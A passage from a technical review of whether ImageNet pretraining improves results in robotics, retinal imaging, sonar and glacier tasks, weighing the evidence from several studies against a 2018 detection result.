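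Pretraining aimed at the robot's own task helped far more than ImageNet alone. The CLASS method trains the backbone to give similar features to camera images that precede similar movements. Applying it to the ImageNet weights before fine-tuning raised average success in the varied scenes from 35% to 85%. CLASS still benefited from starting with ImageNet weights. When the researchers started it from random weights instead, success fell on all three tasks they tried, by as much as 64% on Push-T with varied colours.

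Augmenting the training images with random colour changes also raised the ImageNet-pretrained policy's score from 53% to 78% on the varied version of Push-T. Lee and colleagues did not try this with random weights, so it's unclear how much of the 37-point gain would remain with augmentation.

### Medical and sonar classification

If the task gap were the main obstacle in these fields, ImageNet weights should help more with classification than with the tasks above. The medical results are too inconsistent to show that they do.

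*Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found very little benefit from ImageNet pretraining on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. In detecting diabetic eye disease, a ResNet-50 had an area under the ROC curve of 96.7 with ImageNet weights and 96.4 without them, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With only 5,000 training images, the gain grew to about 2 points.

They also tested whether the benefit came from ImageNet features or just from the scale of the weights. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones, which kept the scale but destroyed every learned feature. These networks learned considerably faster than those with standard random weights, though not as fast as those with ImageNet weights. Scale alone therefore explains a good part of the gain in speed. On the large datasets, pretraining hardly improved final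 accuracy, so there was little gain in accuracy to explain.

A more recent study reports much larger gains on similar images. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch on four retinal tasks. Three used colour photographs, and one used cross-sectional scans of the retina.

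| Task | Images | Average accuracy, scratch | Average accuracy, pretrained | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions, retinal scans | 24,000 | 91.8 | 96.9 | 5.2 | 63% |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | 87.4 | 98.1 | 10.7 | 85% |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 9.1 | 49% |
| Grade of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 48.7 | 67.1 | 18.4 | 36% |

Pretraining raised accuracy by the fewest percentage points on the greyscale scans, and Isztl and colleagues suggest on that basis that ImageNet features transfer better to colour photographs. But training from scratch already gave 91.8% accuracy on the scans, so there was less to gain. The scans rank second when the gain is measured as the share of errors that pretraining removed.

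The averages also cover different networks. The pretrained group has eight or nine models, some of them pretrained on retinal images or with DINOv2, while the scratch group has four. Gains are still large when the same architecture is compared with and without pretraining, but they vary between architectures. On macular oedema, ImageNet weights added 20.3 points to a small Swin transformer and 4.2 to a convolutional ConvNeXt of similar size. On glaucoma, they added 19.9 points to the Swin and 7.5 to the ConvNeXt. This difference suggests that much of the gain comes from the difficulty of training transformers from scratch.

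The training recipe probably made this worse. Both groups trained for 100 epochs with almost no augmentation, which gives models that start from random weights little protection against overfitting. On the smallest dataset, 100 epochs in batches of 256 amount to fewer than 900 weight updates, compared with 540,000 for a detector trained on COCO with the 6× schedule. Each result also comes from a single seed.

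Pretraining on retinal images was not clearly better than pretraining on ImageNet. The best model pretrained on retinal images scored higher only on diabetic retinopathy, with 71.2% against 69.6% for a Swin transformer about a tenth its size.

Sonar classification also uses images that look very unlike ImageNet. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) trained networks to classify whether a patch of seafloor contains a target object, and tested each network on a location absent from its training data. Earlier sonar studies had disagreed about whether pretraining on ordinary photographs helps. Moore and colleagues compared random initial weights with pretraining on photographs, radar and ultrasound, and found that pretraining on other kinds of images improved their large networks. The networks didn't have to locate the target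 within the patch, so this result doesn't show whether pretraining helps when a task depends on position.

### Do these gains contradict the 2018 result?

The 2018 detectors performed equally well with and without ImageNet pretraining after long training on at least 10,000 COCO images, when the test images came from the same collection. None of the recent comparisons with training from scratch reproduces all of those conditions.

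| Study | Labelled data | More training from scratch? | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensink and colleagues | 150 to 118,000 training images | none reported | none reported |
| Gourmelon and colleagues, glaciers | 559 training images | none reported | five |
| Lee and colleagues, robots | 100 to 1,000 demonstrations | no | three |
| Isztl and colleagues, retinas | 2,264 to 143,669 images in all | no | no |

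The glacier and robot experiments were repeated enough times to show that the gains are real under those training recipes. Pretraining also clearly helped in the 2018 experiments on small parts of COCO, whose images are very similar to ImageNet's. A large gain in a specialised field therefore doesn't show that the unusual images caused it, since scarce labels are enough to explain most of it.

The retinal results are the hardest to explain by dataset size, because the largest gain was on a dataset with more images than COCO. However, each retinal photograph has only one label, while COCO has nearly 900,000 labelled boxes. Isztl and colleagues also used minimal augmentation and mostly transformers. Raghu and colleagues found a small gain on the same disease, which suggests that the architecture and training recipe matter more here than anything specific to retinas. These are also classification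 results, so they don't contradict a claim about precise location.

Short training could plausibly explain some of the gains, especially in the study by Mensink and colleagues and on the smallest retinal dataset. It's a less convincing explanation for the robot results. The policies for placing the nut trained for 500 epochs on about 30,000 images, or more than 200,000 updates, so the low learning rate is more likely to have limited them than the length of training.

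Longer training might not close the gap on glaciers, even if it improved the fit to the training images. The network is tested on glaciers it hasn't seen, much as the keypoint study tested on unfamiliar horses, and in that study longer training from scratch didn't catch up with pretraining. More passes over the same five glaciers add no information about what a sixth looks like. ImageNet doesn't contain the test glaciers either, but its features come from a much wider range of shapes and textures, so a network that starts with them seems less likely to rely on details peculiar to the few glaciers in its training set.
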